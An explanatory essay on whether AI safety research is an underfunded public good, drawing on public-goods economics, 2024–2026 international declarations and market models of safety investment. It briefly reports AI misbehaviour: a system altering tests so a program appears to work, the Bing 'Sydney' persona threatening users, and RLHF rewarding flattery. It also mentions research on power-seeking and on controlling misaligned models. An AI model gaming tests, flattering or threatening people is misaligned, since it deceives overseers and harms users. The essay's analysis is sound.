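# Is preventing harmful AI a public good comparable to cybersecurity research?

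## What a public good is and what "AI safety" refers to

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot easily stop anyone from using. National defence is the standard example. Private buyers tend to pay for too little of such a good, which is the usual argument for funding it through taxes. That argument seems to apply to AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and to cybersecurity research, which looks for ways to protect computers and networks from intruders. How well the two compare depends a good deal on what "AI safety" means, because people use the term for at least three things that are different kinds of good.

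### Rivalry and excludability

The two halves of the definition come from two economists. In 1954, Paul Samuelson described goods that everyone enjoys in common, where one person's consumption takes nothing from another's. Economists now call this non-rivalry. Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. A good is excludable if someone can stop others from consuming it. Rice is rival because Sally cannot eat grain that Bob has eaten. A streetlight is non-excludable because, even if Bob pays for it, he cannot stop Sally from walking home by its light. Both examples, and most of those in the following table of the four combinations, come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

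| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: a grain of rice | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| Non-excludable | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea | Public good: national defence |

In this scheme, whether a good is public does not depend on who provides it. A state-run toll road with little traffic is a club good, while a private radio station that anyone can tune in to provides a public good.

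Goods can also move between categories. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to any broadcast, but digital technology now lets broadcasters exclude people who have not paid. Any fence can be climbed, so land is a private good mostly because courts enforce the owner's right to keep trespassers out. Whether a good is public therefore depends partly on technology and law, and partly on what its holders choose to do with it, as with research findings inside AI companies.

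### Free riding and externalities

Free riding is enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how it can stop a project that everyone wants. A radio station costs 150, and Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for it. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and gains 25. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains anything.

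If Sally contributes, Bob gets 100 by not contributing and 25 by contributing. If she doesn't, he gets zero by not contributing and loses 50 by contributing. He is better off not contributing either way, and so is she, so the station never goes on air. Experiments have partly contradicted this prediction, but it remains the standard account of why markets undersupply public goods. A government can solve the problem by taxing both of them, but it then has to guess how much they value the station, because people whose tax bill depends on their answer have a reason to understate it.

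An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as soot from a factory or the pollination an orchard gets from a neighbour's bees. It is different from a public good, though the two are easily confused. The philosopher Baltzly (2024) illustrates the difference with two cases in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*. In the first, three neighbours live on a private, gated gravel road. Charlie pays Alex, a professional paver, to pave it, and Brooke gets a smooth road for free. Brooke's benefit is an externality, but the road is not a public good because the gate keeps everyone else out. In the second, a village of 100 households pays a pilot $10,000 to spray against mosquitoes. If only 60 households contribute, the other 40 receive an externality. If the mayor instead taxes every household $100, the spraying is just as much a public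 good, but there is no externality because every household is part of the deal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia disagrees about the second case, saying that a public good always has positive externalities. The disagreement matters little, because the tax removes the externality by making every beneficiary pay, which is the usual solution to free riding.

The difference in remedies matters more. With an externality, someone is already doing something, but too much or too little of it. A tax on the harm (a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou) can correct the amount, or the affected parties can bargain over it, as Ronald Coase proposed. A public good may not be produced at all, so the remedy has to raise money or bind people to contribute. If a company releases a dangerous AI system, the remedy is a tax, rule or bargain aimed at that company, whereas useful research that no one has begun needs a funder.

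### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

Free riding is worse between states than inside one. A government can tax its citizens and prosecute those who refuse to pay, but no world government can do that to countries. Global public goods, which benefit people in all or most countries, therefore have to be supplied by countries acting alone or by voluntary agreement. Some of these goods are much easier to supply than others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted them into five kinds, mainly by whose effort determines how much of the good there is. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-run effects of AI, reproduced his scheme to apply it to AI, and the table below condenses it.

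| Kind | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Does it need money? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort (best shot) | The most successful effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge, stopping an outbreak at its source | Yes, when countries supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The least careful participant | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
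| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear testing | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for time, oil tankers and cars | No | No, once enough countries take part |

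Knowledge is in the top row, so that row is the most relevant to research. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett worked out when a single country will pay for such a good. Let B₁ be the largest gain to any one country and C the cost of the good. If B₁ > C, that country will probably pay and everyone else benefits. Polio vaccine met this condition. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the research with American patients in mind, and the whole world now uses the vaccine.

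If C is larger than B₁ but smaller than all the gains added together, the good is still worth having, but countries must pool their money, as European states did under a 1953 treaty to set up the physics laboratory CERN. Otherwise the good may go unfunded, even though one success would be enough for everybody. Medicines for tropical diseases tend to be in this position. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000, 10% of the world's research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people.

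Smallpox eradication was also a weakest-link good, because it had to succeed in every country at once. About $100 million in international assistance over roughly ten years produced benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Barrett discounts those benefits at 3%, which gives a present value of $45 billion and a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1. The ratio seems to leave out what poor countries with smallpox spent within their own borders, which was two-thirds of the cost there, so the true ratio is presumably lower, though still very large. Despite the high return, countries gave little beyond what the World Health Assembly obliged them to give, and the programme nearly failed.

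For aggregate-effort goods, the problem is more often enforcement. In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Anomaly (2009) describes Barrett's contrast between two treaties. The Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases, applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly finds this explanation plausible but incomplete. The ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so the Montreal Protocol, which worked, was also easier to agree on.

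Mutual restraint, such as not testing bombs, costs no money, but it is hard because each country is tempted to be the one exception. Coordination does not have this problem. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 because its neighbours already did, and no one had to enforce the change afterwards. The five kinds can overlap, and Barrett's 2006 chapter treats protecting the ozone layer as a matter of both total effort and mutual restraint.

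### Three things called "AI safety"

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use "AI safety" to mean the measures and mechanisms that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. They list seven things that could be the public good, from technical protocols to human autonomy. A coarser division into knowledge, precautions and outcome is more useful for deciding who should pay.

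Knowledge, such as a method for testing whether a model conceals what it can do, is always non-rival because a thousand laboratories can use it at once. Whether it is excludable depends on its owner. The method is a club good while only one company knows it and a public good once it is published, apart from whatever a patent can hold back for a time. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the computing power, funding and skilled people needed to produce such knowledge are all rival and excludable. Similarly, the idea of a steam engine is a public good, while any particular engine is a private one.

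A developer's precautions differ from the knowledge behind them. A company tests its model before release, monitors how customers use it and restricts access to the riskiest functions. The engineers and computers doing this work cannot do it for a competitor at the same time, and the company decides which models receive it, so the precautions are a private good. They also have a positive externality because they protect people who never bought the product.

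A world without AI catastrophe is non-rival and non-excludable on a global scale. One country's safety from such an event doesn't reduce another's, and nobody can exclude a country from it. It belongs with the examples of global public goods that Blomquist and colleagues give: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease, and a low risk of world-scale war. Anomaly distinguishes outcomes people in fact want from outcomes that some moral theory recommends. He complains that Barrett stretches the concept of a global public good by including the protection of human rights on the ground that violations distress people elsewhere. If the distress is the harm, Anomaly objects, covering up massacres might supply the good more cheaply than preventing them. Avoiding an AI catastrophe passes his test because nearly everyone wants it. "AI systems serving the interests of humanity", another item on the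 list of seven, is closer to the human-rights case because people disagree about what it would require.

Baltzly's account of vaccination shows how a precaution can contribute to an outcome that is a different kind of good. An injection is a private good that protects the person who gets it. It also has a spillover, because that person no longer infects close contacts. When enough people have had the injection, the spillovers add up to herd immunity, a public good that no single injection provides. A developer's precautions are related to a world without catastrophe in roughly the same way. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because herd immunity survives some refusals, whereas one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster, as with a weakest-link good.

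An argument about one of the three therefore does not automatically apply to the others. A company may spend heavily on its own precautions without publishing anything that others can use. A developer may also ignore the best methods even when they are free to read.

The harm also has two sources, misalignment and misuse. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, as when a system asked to repair a program instead alters the tests so that the program appears to work. Misuse occurs when people use an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as writing software to break into a bank, in which case the system may be doing exactly what its user asked.

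People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about who should pay, and for what. Some regard AI safety research as an underfunded public good that governments and philanthropists must support because companies will not support enough of it. Others expect developers to pay for safety themselves, since a company whose product does harm loses customers and money. Others would follow the model of cyber defence, in which company spending, public research and shared reports of software flaws already protect computers. Advocates of weapons control think the main problem is a lack of restraint, and want states to limit who can build the most dangerous systems. Advocates of resilience doubt that such limits will hold, and would rather prepare society to withstand harm and recover from it.

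## The case for AI safety research as an underfunded public good

The case for public funding is mainly about the findings of safety research, which anyone can reuse without using them up. These findings spread beyond the laboratory that paid for them, and most of the people who benefit are neither its owners nor its customers. A company or country that counts only its own gains will therefore spend too little on such research.

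### The argument step by step

The claim that safety research can be reused is the easiest part of the case to defend, because knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Blomquist and colleagues go further, suggesting that safety knowledge becomes more valuable as more people help produce it. Some findings are less reusable, though. For example, a report that a particular model gives dangerous answers to one kind of question may be useful only to the company that can fix that model.

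Findings spread mostly through papers, code and people. Blomquist and colleagues expect even a patented advance to eventually influence practice across the field, because AI researchers have long shared their papers and code publicly. Staff also take what they know with them when they change employers. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September 2026, had earlier worked for its rival OpenAI, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

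When rivals can quickly copy a company's safety findings, the company has less reason to pay for the research, and too little gets done. A company that could keep a finding secret would have more reason to pay for it, but other developers would then go without a method they could have used at no extra cost.

A developer's incentive to do safety work is weakened because it bears the whole cost, while much of the protection goes to people who never pay it anything. At a meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, made the related point that markets reward companies for speed and scale, which leaves governments to manage the risk. Some developers agree, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and wrote in September 2026 of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Companies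 may still have a commercial reason to care about safety, but the argument holds as long as that reason is weaker than the full benefit to everyone would justify.

The same reasoning applies to countries. A country that would receive a tenth of the world's gain from a piece of research has a selfish reason to spend up to a tenth of what the research is worth. Blomquist and colleagues also worry about rivalry. A government may hold back on safety research for fear that a competitor will put the same money into offensive AI or economic advantage, leaving both with less safety than either would like.

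### Five developers and one project

Suppose a piece of safety research costs 100. It is worth 40 to each of five developers and 400 to everyone else, for a total of 600. No developer will pay for it alone, because it would spend 100 to gain 40. If all five split the bill, each pays 20 and comes out 20 ahead. The table shows the outcome for each number of payers, assuming they share the cost equally and everyone can use the result.

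| Developers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each developer that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −60 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| 3 | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | – |

The project is worthwhile for those who pay if at least three developers do. But a developer that doesn't pay gains 40, more than any payer does, so each of the five would like the others to go ahead without it. The temptation not to pay is a little weaker than with Bob and Sally's radio station, because if exactly three are paying and one pulls out, the remaining two would each lose 10 and presumably give up, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 7. Five companies that know one another could probably reach a deal.

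Suppose a research project is worth 200 to five developers together and 400 to everyone else. If it costs 100, the developers gain 100 between them by funding it jointly, even though most of the benefit goes to others. If it costs 250, they would turn it down even if they trusted one another completely, although society as a whole would gain 350. At any cost between 200 and 600, someone has to pay on behalf of everyone else. This is a better argument for public money than free riding among developers, which an industry consortium might solve.

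If the cost is again 100 but one developer's benefit rises from 40 to 120, that developer will pay the whole cost even if nobody else contributes, because it still gains 20. The other four each get their benefit of 40 without paying. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough to supply the good whatever the others do. This is the same condition as Barrett's B₁ > C, with companies in place of countries.

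A privileged group gets the good, but often less of it than would be worth having. The large developer gains only 120, so it would refuse a project that cost 130, even though the total benefit is now 680. Part of that 120 may also come from a lead over its rivals, in which case the developer may well fund the research and keep the result secret. The other four developers would then get nothing, and the outside world would get only whatever safety comes from one company's products.

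Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to states. A great power might set and enforce safety standards mainly to serve its own interests, while keeping its technological lead, and other countries would still benefit. They also warn that several great powers acting separately could provoke one another into a race and lose part of what each had supplied.

### Who has made the argument, and about which good

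The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in 2013, about existential risks in general, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Reducing these risks benefits every country and every later generation, but later generations cannot pay their share. So even a perfectly run world government would spend too little if it counted only the people now alive. Bostrom thought one could make a moral case for ranking this good above every other global public good. The good he meant was an outcome, lower existential risk, and AI was one of several sources of that risk.

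Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2017) argued in a report on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that individual nations will tend to underinvest in preventing such disasters because the benefit is global. A disaster of this kind is improbable in any one year, but small probabilities accumulate over time.

AI Impacts had by then applied the idea to AI alone, in a 2016 essay on "friendly AI", meaning a superintelligent system that is safe and that people use for the benefit of all humanity. The essay considers a future in which governments lead development, and it places different parts of the good in different rows of Barrett's table. Solving the technical problems, such as giving a system the right values and keeping it under control, is a single-best-effort good, like asteroid defence. Refraining from seizing the benefits for one's own country is a mutual-restraint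 good. AI Impacts regarded restraint as the harder part, because a country close to superintelligence would frighten others into a race that put speed before safety. It hoped that a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons might develop, perhaps with help from a treaty.

AI Impacts expected that, without a race, governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve the technical problems, since it is often in some country's interest to supply a best-shot good alone, as in Olson's privileged group. This does not fit well with the claim that safety research is underfunded. A rich country that would lose enormously from an AI catastrophe ought to find safety research cheap by comparison. If it still spends little, free riding can't be the whole reason. Its government may doubt that the danger is real, or may not know which research would reduce it, whereas astronomers can at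 least calculate where an asteroid is going. It may also be more afraid of falling behind a rival. An agreement between countries to share costs would do little about any of these problems.

The phrase "AI safety as a global public good" became prominent in September 2024, after a three-day meeting in Venice. The meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' announcement, lists Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that because loss of control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for everyone, states should treat safety as a shared good and cooperate on it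 even while they compete on capabilities.

They made three proposals. States would register advanced models, report incidents to one another and prepare joint contingency plans. Developers would have to present a convincing case that a powerful system is safe before deploying it, with independent audits. Global AI Safety and Verification Funds would pay for independent research, including research into how states can check the claims that developers, and eventually other states, make about their systems.

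Versions of the text differ on how large the funds should be. In the IDAIS copy, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The version that the magazine editor Nathan Gardels reprinted in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* has a target of one third. Either way, the scientists were asking for far more than a few research grants. They also had a reason for outside funding that doesn't depend on free riding. Research on how to check a developer's claims has to be independent to be credible, so it would need other sources of money even if developers were happy to pay for it.

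In the same month, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration, which was meant to foster AI itself as a "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. Someone who holds that view wants powerful systems to reach everybody, whereas a supporter of the Venice view, despite its almost identical wording, may want states to stop certain systems from being built.

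In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues compared these statements with two others from 2024, a Chinese working report released at a conference in Shanghai and the final report of a UN advisory body. They concluded that no single good plays the part in AI that clean air plays in environmental policy. They proposed three layers instead:

- The technical layer contains the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with open tools for testing them.
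- The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it.
- The institutional layer contains governance frameworks and procedures such as those for responding to incidents.

The underfunding argument best fits the knowledge layer and the open testing tools. It fits the rest of the technical layer less well, because one company's precautions are a private good. Blomquist and colleagues compare the safety of AI systems to clean air, but clean air depends on what many factories do, and the filter on one factory's chimney is not itself a public good.

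They also sort safety work by Barrett's kinds of public good. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, would be a best-shot good. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in any country can endanger the rest. Common standards need broad participation, or developers will move to wherever the rules are lightest. The funding argument applies to the breakthrough, because more money for research would not by itself bring monitoring to a country that has none or keep a developer from moving.

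### Statements from 2026

In 2026, governments and the UN adopted much of this reasoning, though mostly in different terms. On 1 July the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released its preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, describing it as independent science "available to every government", which is close to a definition of a public good. On the same day Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, named CERN as a model for shared AI research. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she also wanted countries to strengthen the public institutes that already test AI systems.

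The clearest claim of underfunding concerns a narrower field, public-interest research that anticipates how attackers could misuse AI in cyberspace. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) asked who pays for this research and judged that current funding falls short of the need.

Heads of government were more concerned with control. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders backed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They wanted mandatory testing by developers, common standards, and access to evaluation expertise for countries in every region. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he supported the call because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards will require cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations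 in call for control*. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

Britain and France did sign the next statement. On 9 November, the leaders of nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results. The repository would turn findings that are now club goods into public goods. But the declaration never uses the phrase "public good" and names no sum of money. The signatories agreed to share research that has already been paid for, which does not help fund projects that nobody has started.

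### Computing power, staff and access to models

A finding may be free to use, but the computing power and skilled staff needed to produce it are rival and excludable. Many experiments also require the model itself, which its developer can withhold.

That alone doesn't defeat the argument, since mosquito spraying is a public good even though the plane and the pilot are private goods. But the inputs affect who can produce the good. In 2025, the US had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the UN panel's report, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The same report describes the institutions that could assess AI risks independently as "embryonic". *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) summarises the panel's findings that private companies produced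 91% of notable models in 2025 and that, without outside assessment, the public depends largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that those models are safe.

Even a funder with plenty of money could fail. A university team with a large grant may be unable to test its method on the most capable systems unless the developers give it access. Money spent mainly on salaries could also drive up pay for the few people who can do the work, at least until more people finish training. The leaders who signed the September call asked that independent evaluators get enough access to assess the risks. In Paris, developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to refuse.

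The difference between inputs and findings also affects what a government should ask for in return for funding. If it pays for computing power and leaves the results with one company, it has subsidised a private or club good. It therefore has a reason to require publication, although some safety work also makes systems more capable, and publishing that work has a downside.

### Does the label excuse the leading developers?

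Blomquist and colleagues worry that the public-good label could weaken accountability. People now tend to regard AI safety as the job of the leading AI companies and the states that host them, so it is clear who should act. If safety becomes everyone's responsibility, a developer can more easily wait for someone else to act, or present its own failure as a shared one.

This is a serious objection to calling AI safety as a whole a public good, but a much weaker objection to calling research findings a public good. A government can fund research on how fires spread and still hold a landlord liable for a locked fire exit. It can likewise fund a better method for testing AI models and still punish a company that releases a model without testing it.

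Those who have used the public good label, or the ideas behind it, have generally asked for both collective effort and developer accountability. The Venice scientists wanted international research funds and wanted developers to prove to national authorities that their systems were safe. The Paris signatories spoke of "collective responsibility" while affirming that each actor is accountable according to its role. Developers promised to disclose known risks and build ways of shutting their models down, and governments recognised the need for laws that establish who is responsible for large-scale damage. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA still complained that the agreement lacks a means of enforcement. That complaint is fair, but it would apply just as much to a declaration that never mentioned shared responsibility.

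Blomquist and colleagues propose starting with national rules. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the US first improved safety at home, and those changes later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. National regulators already have authority over particular companies, so a country can hold those companies responsible without waiting for a global agreement.

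If developers remain liable, public funding may replace research they would have paid for themselves. In the five-developer example, if the state pays for the project that costs 100, it covers a bill the developers might have agreed to split, and total research may not rise at all. The state would do better to pay for the project that costs 250, or to make the developers contribute the 200 that project is worth to them. In practice, the state would have to guess these numbers, as it would with the radio station.

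Conversely, Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may do less safety research if governments expect them to share every safety advance and bear the cost themselves. Forced disclosure makes findings easier to copy, which weakens the motive to pay for them. Public funding can offset this if it comes with a duty to publish.

### Does it burden poorer countries?

Poorer countries have a different reason to distrust the "public good" label. It suggests that all countries share a duty to provide the good, and Blomquist and colleagues expect some governments to fear that safety requirements will slow their access to AI and the growth it might bring. In climate negotiations, developing countries similarly worried that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. In response, negotiators wrote the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" into the UN climate convention,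 under which all countries have duties but not the same ones. Critics of climate policy have also objected to treaties that impose uniform duties for a problem that countries caused very unequally. The inequality is extreme in AI, where a handful of countries build the most advanced systems.

The economic argument is that voluntary payments will fall short. It does not determine how to divide the bill, so not everyone has to pay the same. The countries that host the leading developers could pay for nearly all of the research, and Sierra Leone, which signed in Paris, could use the results for free. A safety requirement is more likely than a research programme to be a burden, because it can raise the price of AI systems or delay them.

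Some defenders of the label answer that safe AI would make every economy so much richer that it hardly matters how the costs are divided. Blomquist and colleagues don't think developing countries can rely on that. If those countries don't help design the rules now, they could miss the early benefits and have no influence over later decisions.

Free findings are also of limited use to a country that can't apply them. Many developing countries depend on AI systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or adapt", according to *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), WAM's account of the UN panel's report. A published test for dangerous behaviour helps little without people who can run it and a developer that will let them. This is a reason to fund training and equipment along with the research. The leaders behind the September call asked for wider access to trusted evaluation.

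Such help can create dependence. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's plans for spreading AI rely on investment and expertise from the large companies that already dominate it, and so could strengthen their position. McNeil is writing about the adoption of AI, but the same could happen in safety research if a country's evaluators get their training, tools and computing power from the company whose models they are supposed to check.

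## The case that developers will pay for safety themselves

The argument for public funding depends on a gap between what safety research is worth to everyone and what it is worth to the company that pays for it. The opposing view is that this gap is small for most safety work, because an unsafe AI system is usually also a bad product. If that is right, government funding for safety research will mostly pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

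### Why safety might pay for itself

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts the commercial motives for safety research into reputation, regulation and usefulness. A reputation for safety helps a company attract customers and staff, and an accident can damage it quickly. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, for example, an alter ego called "Sydney" threatened users. Regulation gives companies a reason to develop the tests and explanations they need to sell in a particular market. Customers will also pay more for a system that reliably does what they ask.

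The desire to make products useful is probably the most dependable of these motives, since it doesn't require a scandal or a new law. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false claims that chatbots present as fact. A chatbot that invents a company policy causes trouble for the business using it, and this kind of unreliability has slowed the financial sector's adoption of AI in its core work. A developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so Trout expects competition to produce plenty of investment in preventing frequent accidents that hurt customers.

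Secrecy strengthens the commercial case. A developer that finds a better way to prevent false answers can keep the method as a club good and sell a more reliable product until someone else works it out. Developers also keep some methods secret for safety, because attackers could use a description of a model's defences to get around them. But even if every developer has reason to invest, the least careful one may still lack methods that another developer found years ago.

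### Safety work that improved the product

The best example for the commercial case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a language model's answers and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, which doesn't make it good at following requests. Given a question, it might continue with more questions.

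Researchers published the technique in 2017. Delaney and colleagues write that it began as a safety technique and turned out to make systems much more helpful. It also made chatbots less likely to insult users or give advice on committing crimes, so it served all three commercial motives. Companies have refined it extensively since, and Trout notes that it remains central to the most advanced systems.

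RLHF was profitable even though any developer could read the 2017 paper, because the gain in usefulness was large enough to be worth having even when rivals had it too. This supports the commercial case, because it means that free copying doesn't always remove the motive to invest. It is less clear that the companies would have paid for the original research if they had known only that it would make systems safer.

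The technique also rewards whatever the raters like, which may include flattery or wrong answers that sound right. As AI systems take on harder work, people will find it harder to judge the results, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a human decides which is right. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were ready to use, such as RLHF, over speculative ones such as debate, because the returns come sooner and are more certain.

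### A model of the market for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how much safety the profit motive would produce in a simple market. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their own products. The firms might be travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the firms make their decisions in this order:

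1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone can predict how the later steps will go, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one. In simplified form, the cost to a firm of producing one unit is

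c = a + b/n^β

where:

- **c** is the cost per unit, including the cost of accidents to the firm.
- **a** is the cost that would remain if the model were perfectly trained.
- **b** is the extra cost of accidents when the model has had only minimal safety training.
- **n** is the amount of safety training, measured in data points.
- **β** is how quickly training reduces accidents.

If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the avoidable cost b/n^β, and sixteen times as much to cut it to a quarter. In 2002, the economists Gordon and Loeb used a cost of the same form for security breaches.

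The n in this formula combines the firm's own training with the provider's. The provider's data suit any one product less well, so Tsoy raises the number of the provider's data points to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points count as only 100 of a travel agency's own. But every agency that buys access gets the same benefit, which makes the provider's safety training a club good for its customers.

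#### Why the firms invest a lot and the provider may not

Each firm has a target level of safety, and to reach it does whatever training the provider has not already done. Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it wins customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, but they have only moved from one firm to another.

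Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. With five firms, β equal to 1, and products that are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), each firm's target is about 1.9 times the level that would maximise industry profit. It is about 9% above the level that would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is profits plus what consumers gain from their purchases. If the products are less alike, at 0.3, the target is about 10% below the level that would maximise market welfare.

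This doesn't mean that competition makes products too safe, because market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition can also lower the safety target, because as the number of firms grows, each sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents.

The provider, by contrast, loses nothing directly from accidents in the basic version of the model, and it profits from safety only because firms will pay more for access to a safer AI model. It bears the whole cost of its safety training but has to share the benefit with the firms when they bargain over the price. If the provider gets half the gains from each deal through a subscription fee, ρ is 0.5, and the firms also do some training of their own, the provider will do only a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit.

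The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more training, but each bargains separately. They are like the five developers who would all gain from a shared project that none will fund alone. However, as long as the firms are topping up the provider's training to reach their own target, more training by the provider would save them money without making their products safer. Products become safer only when the provider's training alone exceeds that target.

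#### Minimum safety rules

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety for the finished products, but this would change nothing unless the minimum exceeded the firms' target. The firms would then have to do more, and the provider would do at least as much as before. If the regulator instead set a minimum for the provider's model, the firms would cut back their own training. A modest minimum would therefore lower the industry's costs without changing safety, while a stricter one would raise safety.

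Neither rule reduces safety in Tsoy's model. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, a weak rule could reduce safety investment. The results differ because the models treat costs, competition and bargaining differently, so it would be unwise to rely on either when designing an actual rule. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, and finds that a very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to give up using its model.

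The most important limit of Tsoy's model is that it excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. In the model, accidents increase in proportion to use, and the penalty for too little safety training is small compared with the rest of the firm's business. None of this would hold for an AI system that helped someone start a pandemic. The model therefore gives good support to the claim that travel agencies will pay for polite and accurate chatbots, but none to the claim that the market will prevent disasters.

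### What the companies published

Published research gives some idea of which kinds of safety work companies pay for. Delaney and colleagues searched a large preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept the 80 papers on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each into one category. Partly because some research stays unpublished, they also judged how much commercial reason a company would have to work on each category. The last column summarises their judgements.

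| Research area | Papers | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback | 31 | Strong, because it makes products more helpful |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Indirect, through better model design and recruitment |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong, because it opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong, because regulators increasingly ask for them |
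| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Weak while systems are not capable enough for it to matter |
| Honesty | 3 | Strong where the methods work |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak, because any product is years away |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Moderate, with help from privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Weak or negative |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Mixed, because blame is hard to assign |
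| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Limited, though it could allow wider use |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. This fits the commercial case fairly well, although much of the interpretability work comes from one company, Anthropic, whose history and values may explain its interest better than profit does.

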